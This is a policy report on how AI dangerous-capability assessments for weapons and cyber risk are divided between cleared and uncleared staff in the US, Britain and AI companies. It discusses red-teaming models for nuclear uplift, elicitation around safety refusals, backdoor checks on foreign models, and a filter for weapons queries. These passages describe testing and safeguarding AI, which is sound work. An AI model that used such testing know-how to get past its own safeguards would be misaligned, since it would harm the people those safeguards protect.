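# Dividing cleared and uncleared work in the assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

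## What is divided, and which rules draw the line?

Dangerous-capability assessment means testing what an AI model can do to help cause mass harm, and interpreting the results. AI companies and government institutes mostly test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with serious cyberattacks. Part of that work needs controlled content, meaning information that law or policy restricts to certain people. A government may have classified it, export rules may cover it, or its owner may withhold it.

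This creates a staffing problem. Many of the people who know how to test language models have no security clearance, and many are not citizens of the country whose secrets are involved. People who have spent their careers working with weapons secrets tend to have clearance but not know how to test language models. An organisation that needs both kinds of knowledge has to divide the work, and however it does so, a person, a text or a piece of code must cross between the cleared and uncleared sides.

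In a fictional example, a team of three works for a firm in the United States. A federal agency has hired the firm to find out whether a new model would help a small group of amateurs plan a biological attack. The engineer, a Brazilian citizen on a work visa, builds software for testing models. The virologist is American and has never held a clearance. The analyst has studied foreign weapons programmes for fifteen years and holds a Top Secret clearance.

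### One assessment, from threat to safeguard

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to take three steps before writing any test questions. They first establish which decision the results will inform. They then write a threat model, which describes who might do harm with the AI model's help and how. Finally, they identify the abilities that would help those people do it and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, a decision-maker worries that software developers inside critical infrastructure, who have no security training, might use an AI model to attack their employer. The test leaves out ordinary programming, because these developers can already program, and it also leaves out scouting the target from outside. It covers the ability to move from machine to machine inside a network, and the threshold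 is code that does this and will probably evade standard security products.

Nothing in that example is secret, but a weapons case might involve secrets. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to concentrate on bottlenecks and the hardest parts of the work, and the best evidence about what made a past weapons programme fail may be classified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states' own use of AI. Even the threshold can be secret. A presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified benchmarking process to set one for cyber capabilities. Threat modelling therefore involves controlled content, and a mistake at this stage undermines all the work that follows.

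The next step is writing the tasks: the questions or exercises, the reference answers and the marking scheme. Uncleared people can do much of this with proxy tasks, which are open test items meant to demand the same skills as controlled ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives making a pharmaceutical and growing low-risk bacteria as typical examples. Writers need to know more about the dangerous activity as the tasks get closer to it. Scores on proxy tasks also have to be read cautiously. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a public chemistry test whose makers left out anything too sensitive to release. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, but the report warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

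The test harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores it. Building one takes programming and machine-learning skill but no weapons knowledge. The same is mostly true of elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Testers look for the prompts, tools and number of attempts that get the best performance, and make sure that refusals from safety training aren't hiding an ability. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), would have developers disclose which safeguards were active during a test and how the testers adapted to them.

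Elicitation is hard to separate from controlled material, because an engineer improves a prompt by reading what the model got wrong, and a transcript of a model working on a controlled task is likely to be controlled itself. Running the test takes no special knowledge, but once the tasks are classified, the computer, the logs and whoever maintains them all belong on the cleared side.

Subject experts do the grading, and one large example comes from the uncleared side. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, some with help from a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. The study used 67 experts as graders. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether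 a model had contributed, and another grader joined when scores differed too much (by three points on an 11-point scale, for instance). Graders qualified through doctoral study, weapons expertise, or long experience in fields such as reactor operation, policing and intelligence, and the criteria did not include a clearance.

So it is possible to run a whole assessment, even a nuclear one, without listing clearance as a requirement. It is harder to judge how accurate the graders' numbers are, because nobody carried out any of the plans, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the experts' estimates of success are projections. A cleared grader with access to records of real programmes might plausibly make better projections, but there is no way to check this from the study.

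Interpretation turns scores into a finding. Gupta and colleagues fixed their rule in advance. The model would count as giving material help only if it improved some measure of plan quality by at least 10% of that measure's range, with statistical significance at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to do so both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an existing plan. Only the radiological domain met this rule. But all four domains crossed the threshold on another measure, which compared the model's instruction with an expert teacher's, with between 19% and 69% of ratings at expert level. Someone has to decide which of these results should cause alarm. That decision depends on what real attackers lack, which is part of the threat model, whose sources may be secret.

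The last step is the decision or the safeguard. Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updated its content filter, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The engineers who build such safeguards have to know what to block, so even a perfectly sealed assessment needs some way to send its findings out of the closed side.

NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, divides automated testing into three stages: defining objectives, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The second stage requires most of the machine-learning skill. Apart from the tasks themselves, most of the controlled content is in the first and third stages.

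### Clearance and need-to-know

"Cleared" work is subject to at least four requirements under separate rules, though people often speak as if there were only one. Meeting one requirement does little toward meeting the others.

A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with material of a given sensitivity. US classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526 of 2009, *Classified National Security Information*, which sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if that harm is damage to national security, Secret if the damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. A report on the step where a foreign weapons laboratory keeps failing might be Secret, or Top Secret if it would expose the spy who supplied it. Ordinary information is open unless an authorised official classifies it.

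Britain clears people for posts. The government guidance *National security vetting* describes the two levels that matter most here, Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC allows frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET. It involves checks of criminal, credit and Security Service records. DV allows frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET, and adds a long interview, a full review of finances and interviews with referees. Someone who looks after a server of SECRET test items would need SC, while a scientist who reads TOP SECRET intelligence every week would need DV.

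Need-to-know is a further condition. Under the US order, a person may see classified information only with a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a determination that they require that specific information for an authorised government function. The analyst's Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself give access to a file on foreign submarines. The order also requires agencies to establish the need before they start the clearance paperwork, so the virologist cannot get cleared just because somebody might want her advice next year.

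### Restricted Data

In the United States, nuclear-weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, created by the Atomic Energy Act rather than by a presidential order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until an Energy Department official rules otherwise. This reverses the ordinary procedure, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

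Restricted Data is a narrower category in practice than its definition suggests. The regulation presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones, are Restricted Data. It also presumes that basic physics, chemistry and biology are open, such as a table of plutonium's properties at room temperature. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the Act, unlike the export rules, applies even to academic researchers.

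### Nationality

Nationality is a separate matter, although in the United States it overlaps with clearance because agencies ordinarily clear only citizens. Britain reserves certain civil-service posts for its own nationals but does not automatically bar foreign citizens from vetting. The UK's AI Security Institute requires DV for its chemical and biological team and a period of UK residence, but may consider applicants of any nationality, according to its *Expression of Interest*.

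The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), a provision of the US Export Administration Regulations, treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016) covers visual inspection as well as spoken and written exchanges, so a colleague who shows a Brazilian engineer a controlled specification on a screen has exported it to Brazil. This applies even if the specification is an ordinary, unclassified commercial document.

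Releasing source code counts as a deemed export, but releasing object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents, so getting a green card would solve the engineer's deemed-export problem but not his clearance problem. The separate rules for military technology are stricter about personal history, counting every country in which a person holds or has held citizenship or permanent residency, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The government can also apply export controls to AI models themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a June 2026 directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

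Two exclusions in the Code of Federal Regulations limit how far these export rules restrict science. The first covers published information, which is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The second covers the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share. The virologist can discuss a journal article with the engineer, or her own unpublished results if she means to publish them, but she cannot show him the controlled manual for equipment she used. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* says that most university research therefore involves no deemed export. The second exclusion fits dangerous-capability assessment less well, because it depends on openness, which a team gives up when it agrees to withhold its results on security grounds.

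### An owner's own restriction

Some material is restricted only because its holder chose to restrict it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and private tests of high-risk work that corresponds directly to harmful agents. Holding a clearance does not entitle anyone to see the private tests.

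Owners may restrict material because it is hazardous, commercially valuable or personal. Even harmless test questions are worth keeping private, as Gekker and colleagues illustrate with a software flaw. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may produce the solution from memory, and the test no longer measures its ability to discover anything. In practice, access is arranged by contract, which makes owners' restrictions the most negotiable of the barriers. These restrictions also apply to governments, so an AI company may refuse to show its users' conversations even to our analyst, who has the highest clearance in the room.

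### How harmless pieces become sensitive

Uncleared people who keep to open sources can still produce sensitive material, because a collection can be more sensitive than anything in it. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. An earlier wording of the nuclear rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification by association or compilation*, went further and let classifiers act on added value such as completeness. Similarly, in British vetting, a person may need SC merely because they will know enough to form a comprehensive picture of a SECRET project.

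Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts the best-known case, from 1979, in which the journalist Howard Morland wrote an account of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* magazine using interviews and public material. The government did not dispute that the underlying science was public, but it objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication. Three years earlier, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, had designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and according to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified that design too.

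A set of test tasks is such a compilation. Suppose the virologist writes two hundred questions from textbooks and journals, each harmless on its own. She groups them by stage, marks the stages she thinks would stop an amateur, and attaches an answer key. The engineer adds a column showing which questions the model gets right. The spreadsheet is now an annotated guide to where the difficulties lie and how much a machine can help with each. If her guesses about the difficult stages match a classified assessment, the spreadsheet may itself warrant classification, and neither she nor the engineer can tell whether it does.

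Because they work under a government contract, the executive order applies to them. A contractor without classifying authority who believes that new material requires classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This rule is weak because it depends on someone recognising the problem. The people best placed to do that have read the classified assessment, and the virologist has not. An independent group that works from open sources and for no government mostly falls outside the order, which covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it.

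The rules for nuclear information are less clear. Zhang and Henderson hold that Restricted Data includes what a private person works out alone, and that a model's output could qualify even if the model assembled it from public sources. But under the regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. These positions are hard to reconcile, and a private tester with a worrying transcript would have trouble determining its legal status before such a decision. Criminal liability for communicating Restricted Data requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson suspect that AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risk could help a prosecutor prove that someone had such reason to believe. Their concern is reasonable, but there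 is little precedent behind it. The *Progressive* ruling came from a single trial judge, and the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

Uncleared staff also cannot find out whether something is classified or accurate by asking cleared colleagues. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy of suspect material in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original. If the team's next job were nuclear and the engineer had found an alarming web page, the analyst should say nothing about it, whether the page was accurate or nonsense.

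### What crosses: people, text or code

The four designs are easiest to keep apart by asking what each one sends over the line.

A secure reading room gives approved people brief access to material on the other side of the divide, which they may read but not take away. The agency approves the virologist, who spends two days reading the analyst's classified study of past programmes and leaves without notes but with a better idea of which tasks matter. The engineer has to stay outside. Replacing the classified study with an unclassified but export-controlled manual would not help him, because letting him look at it would already count as a release. If the room instead held an AI company's private test set with no export-controlled technology in it, signing a confidentiality agreement might be enough to let him in.

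A rotating cleared reviewer is an outside expert who receives a clearance for a limited term, checks work on the closed side, and then returns to open work. She also crosses between the two sides, but she stays for months. The agency might clear the virologist for eighteen months to examine the analyst's tasks and regrade a sample of answers. British policy could allow something like this, since whoever owns the risk may set a shorter clearance for a category such as subcontractors. When her term ends, the virologist returns to her university and loses her access, but she is still bound to secrecy.

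A sanitized summary gives uncleared people a finding with the controlled content removed. The analyst might write that tasks on troubleshooting deserve more weight than tasks on recalling facts, without explaining why. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, did something close to this when they built a filter to detect nuclear-weapons queries. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so NNSA supplied example prompts and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them. In a preliminary test on these invented prompts, not real traffic, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

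A summary can contain even less detail. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who must withhold sensitive details give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the public report. Outside readers then receive only an assurance about those details from a party that has seen them.

In a split pipeline, uncleared staff write the test software and pass it to cleared staff, who add the controlled content and run it. The engineer writes the harness and debugs it on the virologist's proxy tasks, then hands it to the analyst, who loads the real tasks on a closed computer. This handover gives the engineer no controlled information, because he wrote the code himself. But if the harness crashes halfway through task 40, the engineer can't read the log that would explain the crash, because it contains text from the task. The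 analyst, who has never debugged a harness, has to describe the fault to him without describing what the model was doing at the time.

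## Who does which part of the work today?

In the United States, the Commerce Department runs unclassified tests of models, and the agencies that hold the relevant secrets run the classified ones. Britain does both kinds of work in one institute, whose rules on clearance and nationality vary by post. In both countries, it is fairly easy to find out which office is responsible for a test but much harder to find out who writes or runs the tasks.

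### Open tests at Commerce, classified tests elsewhere

President Biden set out the American division of this work in a national security memorandum in October 2024. He made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then known, the main point of contact for AI developers and told it to lead voluntary unclassified testing of models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems' ability to act autonomously. He assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, which already administers Restricted Data.

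Classified tests were assigned to the agencies whose secrets they would use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up a cyberattack. NNSA also had 120 days to work towards facilities that could run both classified and unclassified nuclear tests, using Restricted Data and classified information about threats. It also needed technical and legal ways to move companies' models into those facilities quickly. It was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of having a model at the right classification level. Under this plan, the model goes to the agency, so the company's engineers never have to see the test tasks.

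Chemical and biological weapons were the least settled area. Biden asked for a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days and a pilot project at the Energy Department within 270. The roadmap had to address the risk that outsiders might mistake a secret test of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon for work on making one. The cleared work was split between departments, with Homeland Security supplying information about threats and helping interpret the results, and Energy providing the expertise and facilities.

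Agencies were also to send their results to the institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommended safeguards. Classified findings would therefore have reached developers through the institute, which led only unclassified testing. Its staff would have needed either clearances or versions of the findings that uncleared people could read, and the memorandum doesn't specify which. The memorandum contains only instructions and deadlines, so it doesn't show which of these tests the agencies ran.

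The Trump administration kept the basic division. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into CAISI and assigned it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security. Its priorities were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies on methods and tests. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and did not limit that work to unclassified material.

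Part of the open work happens outside government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built under a research agreement with CAISI (by then abbreviated CAISSI). The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts curated the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models got roughly half right on average, and the best got 67%.

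Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government brought knowledge of the risks and the company brought the capacity to build good tests. He thought the government should then analyse the results and make the policy decisions. FedScoop mentions no clearance requirement for anyone involved. Scale keeps the test questions private as their owner, not because they require clearance.

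### Classified testing reaches CAISI

By May 2026, CAISI's agreements with companies had begun to provide for classified work as well. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published that month by its parent institute, NIST, reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and they "support testing in classified environments". Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with NIST that gave it early access to their major new models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

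CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes elicitation easier. Staff from other parts of government could take part in the evaluations, and they regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

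TRAINS is the main publicly documented link between CAISI's testers and the agencies that hold classified information. An intelligence officer on the taskforce could review one of CAISI's unclassified cyber tests and warn that it gives too much weight to an easy step. That warning would be, in effect, a very short sanitized summary. NIST doesn't list the member agencies or say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

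Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but the May announcement doesn't show that any classified testing has happened yet, since an agreement can support such testing before it begins. The announcement also doesn't specify whose staff would run the tests. CAISI's engineers would need clearances if they ran the tests themselves, but not if CAISI obtained the model and NSA ran it on closed computers.

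The centre has little money to build a cleared workforce. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has also lost staff, stopped publishing its research, and had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. NIST's head is also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently begun sending reports informally to a White House office.

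### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump gave the security agencies the leading role for cyber capabilities in Executive Order 14409.

Under the order, the Treasury Secretary, the director of NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. The order doesn't mention CAISI, so the centre can formally contribute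 to the benchmark's design only through NIST's director.

The director of NSA decides whether a model is covered. The order requires the director to consult several officials first, including the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but it doesn't list the Commerce Department. The director both helps set the standard and judges models by it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes this double role.

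Developers are asked to do three things, all voluntary. They can ask the government whether a model they are still developing would be covered. If it would, they can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they can help choose those partners. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

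A company that gives testers access to its model may set conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure to protect its secrets. A classified cyber assessment therefore involves two sets of controlled content, the government's tasks and the developer's model, and each side has reason to limit what the other sees.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can't opt out of NSA's oversight. A company may decline to hand over its model early, but it has no say in whether NSA sets a threshold or where that threshold is.

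The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". How much a company can learn this way depends partly on whether any of its employees have clearances. If none do, NSA can still pass on a bare verdict or a sanitized summary. A cleared engineer with a need to know might see which tasks the model solved and how.

The Congressional Research Service observes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not define roles for technical jobs such as developing the benchmark. Three officials are accountable for the process, but under the order NSA staff, a contractor or CAISI engineers could write the harness. The order covers only cyber capabilities and does not move chemical and biological testing from CAISI or nuclear testing from the Energy Department.

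### A framework that is itself secret

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

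The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the document's text under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One was a seven-page paper dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For that paper, officials cited the exemption for classified national security information, among other exemptions. Uncleared engineers apparently are not allowed to read all the rules under which the government will test their models.

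The public knows about the framework's contents through people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download once released. During the review, covered models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so several offices would need people with the right clearances.

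Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This way, the government tests roughly what the public will get. But the testers have a month at most, and if they find a problem late in that month, the developer has little time to respond before the planned release.

The most important detail for the division of work is a limit on employees' access to the model during the review. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit to apply to the company's own staff. If she is right, the people who know the model best could be shut out when cleared testers need their help to draw out its full ability. A strict limit might therefore make scores too low, though one that only stopped the company from using the model for its ordinary business might not affect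 the test. It isn't clear from the published accounts how strict the limit is.

At the end of August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" might mean using a model through a service its developer controls, installing a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks.

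On a company's own service, its engineers can fix a fault within minutes, but NSA can't enter a classified task unless the service is approved to handle it. On a government computer, the task is safe, but the company's engineers are not there to fix faults. Kosiba did not name the companies involved, and Defense One found nothing in his remarks showing that the early-access programme was fully operating.

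### Britain's cleared team in a mostly open institute

The UK AI Security Institute's job notices are the best public evidence of how it divides its work. They are useful because they attach rules to particular duties, which the American documents rarely do. However, they describe the people the institute wants to hire, who may differ from those already there.

The general rule is fairly relaxed. New staff must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the pre-employment check for government work. The AI Security Institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, a level below SC, and says it will state any higher requirement "by exception" in the job notice. It may also consider any nationality, so the Brazilian engineer from the fictional team could reasonably apply for a post under this rule.

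The Chem-Bio team, which requires DV clearance, is one of the exceptions. It wants people to design and run evaluations, develop benchmarks, build elicitation tools, model threats and turn findings into recommendations, which is nearly all the work of an assessment.

The AI Security Institute also restricts who can do harness work for its chem-bio team. Its *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* post involves building the team's shared platform, including evaluation frameworks and systems for running AI agents. The main requirements are good Python and experience with cloud computing, and familiarity with computational biology is a bonus. The post is open only to UK nationals, and the engineer must obtain SC and may have to undergo DV.

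The same conditions apply to the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, a £125,000 post. According to the notice, the lead will "work across classification systems" and build up the team's access to secure computers. This may be why the conditions apply, since anyone who maintains those computers could come across controlled content in the logs.

The nationality requirements are harder to explain. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advertises for someone to investigate what specialised biological AI models might enable, which is about as close to the sensitive subject matter as a post can be. The scientist must obtain both SC and DV clearance. But the notice, unlike the two for engineers, doesn't reserve the job for UK nationals. The application form asks whether the candidate is a citizen of a country in the Five Eyes intelligence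 alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand), but doesn't explain how the institute will use the answer.

The scientist faces a firmer vetting requirement than the engineers but a looser nationality rule. If the institute were separating tooling from content and reserving the content for insiders, the scientist should face the stricter nationality rule. The difference may reflect the engineers' access to secure systems, or it may be the result of untidy drafting. The senior engineer's notice restricts the job to UK nationals but, a little further down, includes the standard sentence welcoming applicants of any nationality. The engineering lead's form includes a standard list that admits Irish, Commonwealth and some European citizens. The residence requirements are also inconsistent. The team's general call for applicants requires five of the last ten years in the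 UK for DV, while the individual notices give a figure of around ten years.

The evidence fits a division between the Chem-Bio team and the rest of the institute better than one between tooling and content. Coders and scientists in Chem-Bio all need at least SC, while the institute's default is lower. But code probably passes between the team and the rest of the institute. Both engineering notices include sharing tools and infrastructure with Core Technology, a separate group within the institute, and neither gives that group's clearance or nationality rules. If Core Technology hires under the general rule, uncleared people are writing code that the cleared team then adapts and runs, so the work is partly split between cleared and uncleared people. If its engineers face the same conditions as Chem-Bio's, sharing code with them creates no such split.

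Clearing both engineers and scientists avoids the split pipeline's trouble with crash logs, because a programmer can read the failed task and ask a virologist about it. But it also means the institute turns away every foreign programmer who might have built the platform. Applicants don't need a clearance when they apply, though. The institute sponsors them through vetting, so it can recruit from AI companies and universities as well as from government.

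### Cleared staff at AI companies

AI companies disclose very little about whether the people who assess their models hold clearances. They describe the tests and sometimes the testers' professional backgrounds. Amazon, for example, listed experience in intelligence as one way to qualify as a grader. Someone with that background may once have had a clearance, but a lapsed clearance gives no access to new material.

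A company can take part in classified testing without any cleared staff by giving the government its model to test and waiting for an answer. It can also build a safeguard without seeing classified material, as Anthropic did with its nuclear filter. Cleared employees become valuable when the company wants to help with elicitation on a closed computer, or to dispute a finding by examining the evidence for it.

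Demand for cleared staff at AI companies will probably grow. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a second directive telling the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include joint testing. For joint work on classified threats, companies would need cleared staff, which smaller companies may find harder to arrange. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework.

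### The steps, body by body

In the table, "cleared" means published rules or notices assign a step to people who need a clearance, or make the process itself classified. "Uncleared" means the material requires no clearance, even if some of the staff hold one. "Undisclosed" means the public record doesn't show whether the step is cleared. The entries for NSA and NNSA are based on their instructions because neither has published a full account of its practice.

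| Step | CAISI | NSA and partner agencies (cyber) | NNSA (nuclear) | UK AISI's Chem-Bio team | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and threshold | Undisclosed | Cleared | Cleared where it uses classified threat information | Cleared | Undisclosed |
| Writing tasks | Uncleared for open tests, undisclosed for classified ones | Cleared | Cleared and uncleared | Cleared | Undisclosed |
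| Test harness | Uncleared for open tests, undisclosed for classified ones | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cleared, but undisclosed for tools from other teams | Undisclosed |
| Elicitation and running | Uncleared for open tests, cleared for any classified ones | Cleared | Cleared and uncleared | Cleared | Undisclosed |
| Grading | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cleared for staff, undisclosed for outside experts | Uncleared in Amazon's study, otherwise undisclosed |
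| Interpretation | Undisclosed | Cleared, with the decision resting with NSA's director | Undisclosed | Cleared | Undisclosed |
| Advice to developers or safeguards | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cleared | Undisclosed |

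## How much survives in a sanitized summary?

People can build a working safeguard from a sanitized summary and still learn very little from it about how dangerous a model is. The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with NNSA is the best-documented example in AI. NNSA gave Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs detailed enough to turn into software, but reports the results of its own tests of Anthropic's models only in broad terms.

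### From secret tests to a shareable list

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking the model to find out whether someone could use it to help develop a nuclear weapon. They tested it in a Top Secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. NNSA then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

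The transcripts stayed inside that closed environment, so the people who could fix the model had no direct way to learn from them.

After a year of red teaming, the two organisations started work on a safeguard. NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it. They then turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

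To test the classifier without exposing users' conversations, Anthropic ran it on the prompts it had generated from NNSA's examples, some harmful and some benign. It sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic used their comments to refine the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

An NNSA expert who checks whether a prompt is harmful passes on only a yes or no. The expert may use classified knowledge to decide, but doesn't have to explain the decision. The answer also doesn't necessarily break the rule against confirming the accuracy of suspect nuclear material, because a question can be worrying even if its premise is wrong.

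Hundreds of labels reveal more than any single one because together they show roughly where the boundary lies between what worries NNSA and what doesn't. NNSA evidently accepted that Anthropic's team would learn this, but it might not accept a wider audience learning it. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Anthropic can share the method this way without sharing the list itself, if each new company gets its own copy from NNSA.

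### What 300 invented prompts can show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Readers can calculate the share of harmful prompts from these figures. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful.

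FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. If it was 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign. The percentages are rounded, so other totals are possible. For example, a set of 316 prompts, 231 of them harmful, would produce exactly the published figures if the classifier missed 12 of the harmful ones.

The record of no false alarms therefore rests on roughly 80 benign prompts. If the classifier's true false-positive rate were 1%, it would still have about a 45% chance (0.99^80) of flagging none of them. That chance is 20% at a true rate of 2%, and falls to 5% at about 3.7%. So the test rules out false-positive rates above roughly 4% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish a rate of 3% from zero.

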